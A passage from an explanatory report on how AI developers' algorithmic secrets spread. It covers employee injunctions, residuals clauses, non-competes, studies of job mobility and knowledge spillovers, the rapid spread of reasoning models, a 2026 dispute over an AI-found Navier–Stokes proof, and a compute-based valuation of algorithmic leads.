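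Both restrictions were to end once xAI confirmed that all of its confidential information in Li's possession had been deleted. Investigators can check whether files have been deleted. xAI's definition of confidential information also included know-how, but nobody could confirm that Li had forgotten it, so in practice the condition could only cover files. After returning to work, Li would still have been forbidden to use or disclose xAI's secrets, but xAI would have had little way to check.

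The order also unintentionally weakened xAI's other suit. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li, so xAI could not argue that Li had used its secrets as an OpenAI employee. Beck Reed Riden points out that quick success against an employee can weaken a later case against the company that tried to hire them. The order may still have been good for xAI overall, since keeping its code away from a competitor probably mattered more than having a stronger lawsuit.

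A temporary restriction can protect a remembered secret if the secret soon loses its value. PepsiCo's plans for 1995 were less useful to Quaker after five months. The same delay might be enough to protect a minor training trick that competitors were about to find, but it would do little for an insight that stays valuable for several years. A longer restriction would be more effective but much harsher, because an AI researcher who can't work on AI for years may lose much of their skill.

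Under section 1836, courts can also award the owner its losses and the other side's unjust gains, or a reasonable royalty. For wilful and malicious misappropriation, they can add up to twice that amount. An owner can recover money for memorized secrets as well as stolen files, as Martin's former employer did, but it has to prove misappropriation, and the money doesn't restore secrecy.

An order against the rival itself would be more powerful. A judge could forbid it to use replay in future training runs, and might restrict a product that already depended on it. But by then the rival's engineers would know about replay too. Some might move to other companies, and the original developer would have to trace the idea through people it had never employed.

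### Agreeing that people may use what they remember

Companies can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance on whether remembered information can be used. A residuals clause in a confidentiality agreement lets the recipient use whatever its staff retain in unaided memory, but the recipient still has to protect or return documents. Many clauses exclude anything that someone deliberately memorized to reuse, and they usually don't grant rights to patents or copyrighted material.

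Suppose the developer wants a chip company to design hardware that runs replay efficiently. The developer shows the company's engineers a set of slides under an agreement with a residuals clause, and the engineers return the slides afterward. Eight months later, one of them is training a model for the chip company and remembers the principle behind replay. The residuals clause lets the engineer use it, but checking the settings against a secretly kept slide would break the agreement.

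Without the clause, using the remembered idea could be both a breach of contract and misappropriation, because trade secret law protects even a memorized secret. The chip company might insist on the clause because it works with several competing developers and can't track where each engineer first heard each idea. Without it, any meeting could lead to a lawsuit over something the company later developed.

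The developer loses protection under the clause for the part of the secret that is easiest to remember. The clause would remove little protection from a 50,000-line training pipeline but nearly all of it from a one-sentence description of replay. It could also weaken the developer's claims against other companies, which might argue that the developer had not taken reasonable measures to keep the idea secret. The developer could avoid much of this risk by excluding training methods from the clause, or by leaving replay's principle out of the slides and giving the chip company only the hardware requirements.

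## What studies of job moves and conversations have measured

It is hard to learn from court cases how often ideas leave in someone's memory, because most of the defendants copied files. Economists and management researchers instead follow thousands of people from one employer to the next, or track where workers from different firms cross paths, and then look for signs that one firm is using what another knew. They use the term "knowledge spillover" when a firm benefits from another firm's knowledge without paying the full price.

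The studies provide good evidence that people take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and weaker evidence that knowledge spreads through conversation. But an employee who joins a rival can help it without giving away any secrets.

### Secrets, skill and talent

Suppose an engineer who worked on replay joins a rival, and the rival's models improve. The engineer may have disclosed a secret by telling the rival's researchers how replay works. Or the engineer may have passed on only general skill, by showing new colleagues how to run cleaner experiments. The engineer may also have had a new idea some months after arriving.

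The original developer is worse off in every case, and the rival's progress may look the same from outside. How the developer should respond depends on the explanation. Telling fewer people about replay would limit disclosure, but engineers who left would still take their skill and future ideas with them. To keep those, the developer has to persuade the engineers to stay.

### How researchers infer that knowledge moved

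Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, quote the economist Paul Krugman's remark that knowledge flows "leave no paper trail". Researchers therefore look for something else to count.

| Measure | What researchers observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Patent citations | One firm's patents cite another firm's earlier patents more often | Ideas that nobody patented |
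| Productivity | A firm sells more, with the same staff and equipment, after hiring from certain firms | What the new staff knew and whether it was secret |
| Phone locations | Phones belonging to workers at two firms are in the same place | Whether the owners spoke, and about what |

Patents are popular with researchers because they are public and name their inventors. A patent also cites earlier patents it builds on or has to distinguish itself from. In large samples, these citations agree reasonably well with inventors' own accounts of where they learned things, but any single citation may mean little. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, point out that applicants add some citations to avoid lawsuits and patent examiners add many others.

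Researchers also use patents to detect job moves. If someone's successive patents belong to different firms, that person has probably changed employers. The method misses anyone who stops patenting, and it can't date a move precisely. It can also record false moves when a company changes its name, so Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, had to check name changes by hand. Otherwise, an inventor at 3M could seem to have left Minnesota Mining & Manufacturing, which is the same company.

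Patent citations have a more basic weakness as evidence about secrets, because they trace the spread of ideas that anyone could have read. An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it. If the developer kept replay secret, a rival would have no patent to cite.

Productivity data can reflect the effects of unpatented knowledge, but they also reflect everything else that makes a firm successful. Phone data come closest to showing people as they exchange ideas, but researchers still need a second measure, usually citations, to show that anyone learned anything.

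### Semiconductor engineers and regions

Almeida and Kogut (1999) were among the first to connect job moves with patent citations. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, they used semiconductor patents to track engineers and ideas, and compared the results across US regions. They found that knowledge tended to stay local where engineers often changed employers within the region.

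In the 1970s, average staff turnover at Silicon Valley electronics firms was above 35% a year, and as high as 59% at small firms, according to AnnaLee Saxenian's history of the region, which Singh and Agrawal quote. Some companies sued departing employees, but the cases were slow or inconclusive, and most firms came to accept losing staff as part of doing business there.

The main weakness of Almeida and Kogut's study is that regions with many job moves also differ from other regions in other ways. Their engineers may also share suppliers, universities and friends, any of which could spread ideas. A later study of computer workers had a similar problem. It found that Californians changed jobs within their region unusually often, but it could not establish whether the cause was the state's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements or local culture.

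Comparing individual inventors is also problematic because a firm is likely to recruit people whose inventions it already admires. It would probably have cited those inventions more than others even if it hadn't hired the inventors.

### What firms do with a new hire's old inventions

Singh and Agrawal dealt with much of this problem by comparing citations before and after each move. Among single-inventor patents applied for between 1981 and 1990, they found 3,976 whose inventor later moved to another firm. They paired each one with a patent from the same year and technical field whose inventor had not moved, giving 7,952 patents. Then they counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent in each of the next 12 years.

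| Citations per patent per year from the hiring firm | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents by inventors who moved | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Comparison patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |

The numbers are small because they count citations from one firm to one patent. Before the move, hiring firms were already citing the movers' patents nearly three times as often as the comparison patents. Anyone who studied only the years after the move would have wrongly attributed this difference to the hiring.

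Subtracting the change in the comparison patents leaves an increase of 0.0246 citations a year. Singh and Agrawal's preferred calculation also adjusts for lasting differences between patents and for their age. It gives an increase of 0.0283, or 202% of the rate before the move. The final version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), reports 219%.

The increase is large in proportion but modest in absolute terms, at about one extra citation a year for every 35 patents.

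Singh and Agrawal then examined who was making the extra citations, using a smaller sample of 2,543 pairs also matched on earlier citations and the inventors' experience. About 46% of the increase came from the new hires' own later patents, another 22% from people who had shared a patent with them, and only 32% from everyone else at the firm. The hires' own share also fell more slowly than one might expect. Eight years after arriving, they still made more than a third of the firm's citations to their old work.

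Nearly half of the effect, then, comes from talented hires continuing to invent. In the remaining cases, colleagues may have learned something from the hire, but probably not a secret, because the hiring firm could have read most of these patents before recruiting the inventor. US patents became public when they were granted, usually less than three years after the application, and the study included only inventors who moved at least three years after applying.

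Firms made much more use of an inventor's patented ideas after the inventor joined them, even though they could already read the patents. The inventor may have explained what the patents left out, as the scientists who had built TEA lasers did for their visitors, or may just have drawn the firm's attention to the patents. Either way, the firms seem to have gained something from the inventor that they had not gained from the patents alone.

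The study can't fully establish that hiring caused the increase. A firm might decide to enter a new field, recruit a specialist and start citing the specialist's patents at the same time. In the more closely matched sample, citations did not start rising before the move, which is evidence against a gradual change of direction but not a sudden one. Singh and Agrawal prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of an inventor's ideas.

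### Michigan's accidental experiment

To measure the effects of job moves, researchers would ideally make moving harder for some people, chosen at random. Michigan accidentally did something close to this in 1985.

A 1905 Michigan law had made non-compete agreements void. In March 1985 the state legislature repealed it as part of a general antitrust reform, apparently without noticing the effect on non-competes. Marx and colleagues found more than 20 pages of official analysis of the bill, none of which gave non-competes as a reason for it. A Michigan employment lawyer told them the change came "really out of the blue". Employers could suddenly enforce agreements that had been void, and Michigan's inventors had had no reason to prepare for the change.

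Marx and colleagues used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who, before the change, had worked in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. These inventors produced 372,908 patents between 1960 and 2006 and changed employers within a state 27,478 times. If the new law affected job moves, they should have fallen in Michigan compared with the other states.

Excluding inventors who worked for car makers, the rate at which Michigan inventors changed jobs fell by 19.8% relative to inventors in other states. The researchers treated the car industry separately because its booms and layoffs could have distorted the comparison. The relative fall came from moves becoming more common in the other states, not rarer in Michigan.

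The effect was stronger for specialists. Marx and colleagues measured how narrow each inventor's technical field was, and found that the rate fell by a further 12.4% for an inventor one standard deviation more specialised than average. They explain this by comparing a programmer who knows the language C++ with a scientist who works on speech recognition. The programmer can take a job in an unrelated industry without breaking a non-compete, but most firms that want the speech scientist compete with the scientist's current employer. The published version, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, reaches the same conclusions about specialists and about inventors whose skills are tied to one firm.

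An engineer who trains frontier models is much more like the speech scientist, so an enforceable non-compete might restrict AI researchers more than the average Michigan inventor. But many of them work in California, where nearly all non-competes are void.

The study measured whether people moved, not what they took with them. A non-compete that kept an inventor from joining a rival also kept the rival from getting the inventor's secrets, skills and future inventions. The study is therefore good evidence that the law can slow moves between employers, but it can't show how many secrets the law protected. It also can't distinguish inventors who resigned from those who lost their jobs.

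Restrictions also hurt the firms that want them. One of the lawyers said that Michigan employers liked having a "hiring shield" but gradually realised that they had lost a "hiring sword", since their competitors' staff were just as hard to recruit. In a follow-up study of the Michigan change, Marx, Singh and Fleming found that enforcement pushed some inventors to move to states where non-competes were unenforceable, and the workers most affected by non-competes may be those whose departure would hurt a state most.

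### IT workers and productivity

Much valuable know-how never appears in a patent. For example, a company that installs a new computer system has to work out how to reorganise its staff around it, and an employee who has done this elsewhere can save the company a lot of that work. Prasanna Tambe and Lorin Hitt studied this kind of knowledge.

Their data came from an online jobs board where about ten million users had posted or updated their employment histories in 2007. The histories included several hundred thousand IT workers and covered two decades. Brookings, a US research organisation, described the sample as up to one-sixth of the country's IT workforce. In an early version of the work, Tambe and Hitt (2010), in *Job Hopping, Knowledge Spillovers, and Regional Returns to Information Technology Investments*, explain how they matched employers to financial records and estimated an equation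 of this form:

log(output) = a × log(capital) + b × log(labour) + c × log(own IT) + s × log(outside IT)

"Outside IT" is the IT investment of the firms a company hired its IT workers from, with more weight on firms that supplied more workers. If *s* is above zero, companies that hire from heavy IT investors produce more than expected from their own staff and equipment.

The final version, *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth* (2014), estimates that other firms' IT investments, through the IT workers companies hired, added 20% to 30% as much to productivity growth as the companies' own IT investments did. Job moves could also explain most of the advantage of being near firms that invest heavily in IT.

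Tambe and Hitt found that hiring from impressive employers predicted higher productivity only when the hires were IT workers. This is their best evidence against the objection that well-run companies may both be more productive and attract staff from such employers. If good management were the whole explanation, hiring salespeople or accountants from the same firms should also have predicted higher productivity. *Are All Spillovers Created Equal?* similarly found that companies became more productive when they hired IT workers from a varied network of firms, but that variety made little difference for other kinds of staff.

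The sample came from a jobs board and, as expected, had too many people who change jobs often. Its members had spent about two years less in their jobs than IT workers in a national survey. This matters little in a study of people who change jobs. A bigger limitation for this report is that the study probably measures mostly general skill. Knowing how to make a new system work in a large organisation is valuable, but few employers could claim it as a trade secret.

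### The same method applied to AI workers

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) applied this approach to AI in *AI Spillover is Different*. They searched 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI-related terms and identified about 1.2 million AI workers. They then examined 3,502 public companies, 2,189 of which had hired AI workers from other firms.

For each company, they calculated the average AI intensity of the firms it hired AI staff from, weighted by each firm's share of those hires. If a company hires 80% of its AI staff from firms where 1% of employees work on AI, and 20% from firms where 6% do, its score is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%.

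Companies with higher scores sold slightly more than others with the same staff, capital and materials. In the main estimate, doubling the score goes with about 0.35% more sales, or $3.5 million for a company that sells $1 billion a year. Wang and colleagues describe AI spillovers as two to three times as large as those from IT, but only after adjusting for the smaller number of AI workers, who were about 0.2% of employees, compared with about 2% for IT workers. Without the adjustment, the AI effect is a quarter to a sixth of the IT effect.

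They also found that the benefit came mainly from hiring out of "flat" firms, which have few layers of management, and firms that run many experiments. They suggest that AI workers there learn to do a bit of everything and can adapt what they know to a new employer. This is plausible, but their measure of flatness is doubtful because it divides a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, which can't exceed 12. A firm with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, and so counts as much flatter than one with 100 employees and four levels, which scores 25. The result may mostly show that it helps to hire from big companies.

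Very few of the 3,502 companies develop frontier models. A retailer that hires someone to improve its sales forecasts probably gains skill rather than a secret training method. The study is therefore better evidence about how companies learn to use AI than about leaks between leading AI developers.

### Trading know-how with rivals

People can pass on what they know without changing jobs. The writer Tom Wolfe described semiconductor engineers in Silicon Valley going to bars after work to gossip and swap stories about technical problems. Such conversations can benefit both sides, though some employers would have been horrified by them.

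For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1987), Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at American steel minimills, which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces. Engineers at these firms routinely helped their counterparts at other mills, including direct competitors, with production problems. They didn't charge for this help, but they expected to get some in return later. Someone who took help without giving any would soon stop getting answers.

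Such trades can make sense for the firms as well as the engineers. Suppose two AI developers each know a different small trick for loading data faster. Each trick is worth $3 million to a developer that has it, plus another $1 million for as long as the competitor doesn't. Each developer gains $4 million if they keep their tricks secret and $6 million if they trade, because each loses the extra $1 million but gains a second trick worth $3 million.

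Now suppose each developer instead has a major training method, worth $20 million in itself and another $50 million while the competitor lacks it. Each would have $70 million in value by keeping its method secret, but $40 million by trading.

Trading know-how is worthwhile when the secret received is worth more than exclusive use of the secret given away. An engineer who follows this rule will help a friend at a rival company fix a slow data loader but keep quiet about replay. Trading should therefore spread small improvements much faster than big ones.

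The rule depends on engineers knowing which secrets are big and caring about their employer's interests. An engineer who tells a friend a secret gets the friend's gratitude and future help, while the employer bears most of the loss. Engineers might also reveal more than they intend, because it can be hard to explain why a data loader has to fetch old passages without explaining replay.

Von Hippel's interviews are good evidence that competitors' employees share know-how on purpose, and of why they do it. But people may forget or conceal some of what they shared, and interviews can't measure how much it was worth. Steelmaking also differs from AI development in the 2020s. Learning to run its furnace slightly better would not have let a mill take over the industry, whereas AI developers often believe that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

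### Meetings in Silicon Valley

Atkin and colleagues tried to measure the effect of conversation on a much larger scale. They used location data that smartphone apps collected between September 2016 and November 2017. If a phone spent at least 20 different hours in a month inside a building occupied by a firm that might file patents, they counted its owner as working there. Their sample had about 51,500 workers in the busiest month, at firms within 50 miles of Stanford University.

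They then divided the region into squares 152 metres across, about the size of a city block. They counted a meeting when two workers from different buildings each spent at least ten minutes in the same square during the same half-hour. If three people from one firm and two from another were in a coffee shop, that counted as six meetings. To allow for phones that reported their location only occasionally, the researchers divided the number of meetings by the number that could have happened while both phones were reporting.

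Firms cited each other's patents more when their workers met more often. This correlation alone is weak evidence that meetings spread ideas, because engineers arrange to meet people whose work they already want to use. Atkin and colleagues therefore used the firms' neighbours to identify meetings that happened for some other reason.

The researchers used meetings between workers at neighbouring businesses to predict meetings between workers at the firms they were studying. Suppose a chip designer and a software company are in different towns, but workers from both towns tend to use the same shopping centre. If lawyers who work next door to the chip designer often end up in the same places as insurance staff who work next door to the software company, the two firms' engineers probably do too, even though the lawyers have no interest in chips. The researchers included only neighbours in industries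 that neither supplied nor cited each other, and ignored meetings within five kilometres of either firm.

On this basis, they estimated that eliminating a quarter of all meetings in Silicon Valley would reduce citations between its firms by about 8%. They also estimated that having a quarter of office workers stay at home would reduce meetings by 17% and citations by 5.2%.

The estimate was about the same whether the researchers used the neighbours' meetings during working hours or at other times. They take this as a sign that it captures the benefits of chance encounters, since any effect on planned business meetings should depend more on working hours. They also cite a study of Prohibition in the United States, which found that innovation fell when counties closed their bars.

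The main weakness is that two workers can be recorded as meeting when their phones were not in the same room, or even in the same square at the same moment. If one worker left a café ten minutes before the other arrived at a gym across the street, that could be recorded as a meeting. Random errors of this kind shouldn't bias the final estimate much, but they mean that nobody knows how many of the recorded meetings included a conversation.

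The method also assumes that the neighbours' habits have no other connection with the engineers' citations. If certain kinds of firm cluster in places with similar neighbours, that clustering could explain part of the effect. Because the citations are to published patents or applications, the engineers may have told each other which public ideas were worth reading. Such advice is valuable, but sharing it harms an employer much less than describing replay would.

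### Applying the results to frontier AI developers

Like the firms in these studies, many of the leading AI developers are close together in California, compete for the same specialists and can't easily stop staff from leaving. The eight moves from xAI to OpenAI are one example. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

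These figures are counts of people, so at most they show where secrets could have traveled. Singh and Agrawal's 219% does not apply to them, because it measures how much more often a firm cites a published patent, and the most valuable training methods are often unpublished. There are also too few frontier developers for the statistical methods that worked on thousands of companies.

Secrecy could make the effect of a move either larger or smaller. A rival can read a patent before hiring its inventor, but it may know nothing about replay until the engineer arrives, so it has more to learn. But the engineer has a legal duty to keep replay secret, while an inventor is free to discuss a published patent. Most people may respect that duty, but studies of published ideas can't be used to measure how many do.

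In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote that people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them. Protecting a large fraction of algorithmic secrets would probably cost too much, Brundage thought, because someone can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. Brundage recommended concentrating on weights while still protecting some algorithmic secrets for a time.

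This is an informed opinion about what is easy to leak. It gives no examples of secrets that leaked, and it may underestimate how much a rival has to work out after hearing the sentence. But it fits the studies' findings on the importance of people, and it comes from someone with experience of the kind of company those studies left out.

Pay is another sign that developers value what researchers bring with them. Wang and colleagues cite reports that Meta offered leading AI researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million in 2025. A company might pay that much for secrets, skill or future ideas, and the size of the offer alone doesn't show which. Meta also cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division that October, which Wang and colleagues take as a reminder that a company can hire brilliant people and still not benefit from what they know.

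### What limits on movement can achieve

Some employers and governments try to limit these movements. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-competes of up to a year for some AI staff in Britain, where courts can enforce them, and paid the staff during that time. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information there.

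A travel limit restricts conversations with people abroad as well as job moves, but it would not stop engineers from two Chinese developers talking over dinner in Hangzhou.

How much a non-compete helps depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose that 7.5% of the people who know about replay join a rival each year, and that a non-compete reduces this by a fifth, roughly the effect in Michigan, to 6%. If people decide independently, the chance that nobody who knows about replay joins a rival within a year is:

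| People who know about replay | Without non-competes | With a fifth fewer moves |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 68% | 73% |

If 50 people know an insight, someone will almost certainly leave with or without a non-compete. Reducing the number who know it from 50 to five helps far more than the non-compete does. The Michigan figure covers moves of every kind, so the effect on moves to direct competitors could be larger. But even if non-competes halved moves to competitors, the chance that none of the 50 would join one within a year would still be only about 15%.

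A strictly enforced cooling-off period, during which people who know secrets may not work for a competitor, does better in this example. With 50 people and no restrictions, the first would join a rival after about three months on average. If everyone had to wait a year after leaving, the first would arrive after about 15 months. The wait adds a year however many people know the secret, which may be enough if replay would be out of date by then.

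The cooling-off period would not stop those 50 people from talking. Someone on paid leave has more time than usual to see friends at other companies, and no longer hears reminders about confidentiality at work. The developer would know exactly when the engineer was free to join the rival, but not whether the rival had already learned about replay.

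## Independent discovery and how long a secret keeps its value

If the engineer on paid leave tells a rival how replay works, the damage depends on when the rival would otherwise have had the idea. If the rival's own researchers would have found replay six months later, the developer loses six months of advantage. If they would have needed five years, the developer loses five years of advantage, or however long replay stays useful if that is shorter.

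Measuring a leak by how much sooner a rival gets the idea makes many leaks look less serious, because competing developers work on the same problems and read the same papers. This measure can also understate the harm. A six-month gain might be enough for the rival to release a better model first and win customers who never return to the original developer. The rival can also spend the research time it saved on something new.

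### Four ways to arrive at the same idea

A rival that starts using replay could have got there in several ways:

- **A leak.** Somebody who knew the method explained it.
- **Independent discovery.** The rival's researchers noticed their own model forgetting and tried returning to old text.
- **Inference from a product.** They studied the developer's released model and worked out how it must have been trained.
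- **A prompted search.** They heard that someone had solved the problem of forgetting, but not how, and put more people on it.

A prompted search can be fast because it concentrates effort. Suppose the rival has ten researchers working on ten different problems, and the one studying forgetting would need ten months to find replay. If the rival hears only that a solution exists, and nothing about the method, it can still move all ten researchers to that problem. They might finish in little more than a month if the work divides up well.

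Keeping secrets from rivals also slows independent discovery across the industry. Suppose six developers, including the rival, are looking for replay. Each has the same small chance of finding it every month and would take 24 months on average working alone. If the first to find it publishes, the rival will have it after an average of 24 ÷ 6 = 4 months. If all six keep quiet, the rival has to find replay itself, which takes the full 24 months on average. A leak therefore does more damage in an industry that has stopped publishing.

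### How soon rivals found out in other industries

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported data from 100 American firms on how fast technological information reaches competitors. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

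Those two periods start at different times. Suppose a developer decides in January 2026 to build a replay system and finishes it in January 2028. By Mansfield's averages, rivals would know about the project by mid-2027, before it was finished, and would understand the system by early 2029.

The averages cover information that rivals got by any route, so they don't show how often someone breached confidentiality. Knowing how a product works also doesn't mean a rival can make it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* looks at a later stage, when firms cite each other's work. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer partly because a firm has to learn about an idea, build on it and publish before a citation appears.

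An AI developer can often test an idea in days, so both kinds of lag might be shorter in AI. The spread of reasoning models suggests they can be.

### Reasoning models, September 2024 to January 2025

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Journalists had been writing about an OpenAI reasoning project since November 2023, first as Q* and later as Strawberry. About ten months before competitors could try the model, they therefore had good reason to think OpenAI was working on reasoning.

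They learned much more from the release of o1. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach o1 to produce a long chain of thought, and that o1 improved with more of this training and more time to think. OpenAI published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning but hid the rest from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Other developers followed quickly:

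| Date | Release | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2024 | A preview of DeepSeek's R1 | 10 weeks |
| Late November 2024 | The weights of Alibaba's QwQ | 11 weeks |
| December 19, 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 weeks |
| January 20, 2025 | The weights of R1, with a paper on how DeepSeek trained it | 19 weeks |

Moonshot AI published a similar method in the same week that DeepSeek published its own. Within days, researchers in Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect on number puzzles, using small models and about $30 of computing power.

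Outsiders could have inferred a large part of the idea from OpenAI's announcement of o1: long chains of thought worked, reinforcement learning produced them, and more computing power helped. They couldn't tell how OpenAI rewarded the model, which problems it trained on or what it had tried without success. Many guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that a second model graded each step. DeepSeek tried both approaches and couldn't get them to work well at scale. It succeeded with a simpler method, rewarding the model mainly for reaching the right final answer.

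In February 2024, before o1 came out, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. After R1's release, OpenAI's Mark Chen said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek later denied doing deliberately.

All four routes could have contributed, and the public record doesn't show how much each one did. OpenAI has never published the full recipe for o1, so outsiders can't check how closely R1's recipe matches it. They also don't know how hard DeepSeek would have pursued reasoning if OpenAI had released nothing. A working method became public about four months after the first product, but it might have stayed secret for much longer without that product.

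### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, a similar question about where an idea came from led to a public argument. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI's AI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", or predict infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

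Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Buckmaster says they spent most of a year on the project, with help from several companies' language models. On August 15 they proved that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluid flow without friction, can blow up under a smooth force. They had a computer-checked proof a week later but held it back while they wrote a readable version.

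In early September, Alpöge received tips that news of their progress had reached OpenAI. On September 6, OpenAI staff told Buckmaster that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a smooth force. Buckmaster called the word "forced" a "bright red flag", because almost nobody else was taking that approach.

Buckmaster had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. He says OpenAI staff denied that the model looked up user data but didn't answer a further question about whether it had trained on the drafts. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and isn't accusing anyone, but he has called for an independent investigation.

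OpenAI gives a different explanation in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It says it began training a new model on August 28 and heard rumours on September 1 that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It then set the model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, it gave each group of agents a different version of the problem, so that together they covered every version, including those that allow an outside force.

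Nearly 100 agents first showed, in about 50 hours, that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents had started.

OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It initially said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The next day it made a stronger statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

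The two statements are compatible because the second covers a shorter period. Those two months include the August proofs, which would have been the most useful part of the work, but not drafts from earlier in the year.

#### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides agree that a rumour prompted OpenAI's search. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The rumour was inaccurate, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved a prize problem, but the search still succeeded in four days. The mathematician Terence Tao, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), warned that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour alone can set off so much AI work.

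They disagree about whether OpenAI also got help with the method. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, although Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said its Euler proof was completely different.

But both groups could have learned that method from the same public source. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that each relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023, the pair had shown that a version of the Euler equations can blow up under an irregular force. The main remaining step was to make the force smooth. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found this work without Buckmaster's drafts.

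Close timing is weak evidence of copying when several groups are working on the same question. Tao (2026) pointed out that a third group released a "completely independent" paper on the Euler equations at almost the same time. That group used a different approach and found a promising candidate for a blowup, but had not proved it.

#### Evidence that could settle it

An investigator could read the messages OpenAI's staff received up to September 5, when the agents found the proof, to see whether the rumour included any mention of smooth forcing or was only that someone had solved a famous problem. OpenAI's prompts would show whether its staff steered the agents towards forcing, and OpenAI says it offered to let Buckmaster see all the prompts. The investigator could also search the 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged while working on Navier–Stokes, find the first use of the method, and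 check whether the agents had read the published papers shortly before.

Prompts and messages would not reveal whether the pair's drafts influenced the model through training. To check that, an independent auditor would need to search the model's training data for the drafts, including those more than two months old. Mathematicians could also compare OpenAI's proof with the private drafts. If both contained the same unusual choice, and it did not appear in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, that would be much better evidence of copying than a shared general method.

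OpenAI holds most of these records, so Buckmaster can't settle the question without its cooperation. Even a full investigation might show that the model had trained on an early draft, but not that the draft made any difference. Testing this directly would mean training the model again without the draft and repeating the search. OpenAI said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, not including any retraining.

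The same uncertainty applies to later work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their proof, released on November 20, that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a proof of the same result for the Euler equations. By then they knew that OpenAI's agents had solved the unforced Euler problem. But Buckmaster had said before OpenAI's announcement that the pair's unpublished work suggested a way to solve it, so they might have finished just as soon without OpenAI's result.

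### Putting a value on a lead in methods

Estimates of algorithmic progress can be used to convert a lead in months into an equivalent amount of computing power. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. The estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023.

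At that rate, a year of progress reduces the computation needed by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. Suppose a developer is a year ahead of a rival on January 1, and someone later tells the rival about all the methods the developer had on that date. If the rival hears after *d* months, the methods reduce its computing needs by this factor:

2^((12 − *d*)/8)

A rival that learns the secrets immediately gains the full factor of 2.8. A rival that learns them six months later has already made half of the discoveries itself, so it gains a factor of about 1.7. After a year, it gains nothing. If a training run would cost the rival $100 million with its own methods, the leak would save it about $65 million immediately or $41 million after six months.

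The calculation assumes that the rival can use the methods at once, although the necessary skill may be hard to acquire. It also assumes that the methods work equally well on the rival's models, that nothing newer leaks, and that the rival makes the same discoveries at the developer's pace.

The last assumption matters most. If only half of the rival's progress duplicates what the developer already knew, a leak after a year would still be worth a factor of 1.7, and the value would take two years to disappear. The result also depends on how far behind the rival is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen insights could save an adversary years of progress. A rival that is six months behind on everything can't save years, but for one that is three years behind, the same formula gives an initial factor of about 23.

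The rate of progress is uncertain too. *GATE* puts the halving time at about a year for AI tasks in general. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses roughly the same rate as Ho and colleagues but warns that automating AI research could speed up progress. The four-month figure below is an invented example of such a speed-up.

| Computation needed halves every | Value of a year's lead | Value if the leak comes six months later | Time for a rival to make up a 2.8-fold gap |
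|---|---|---|---|
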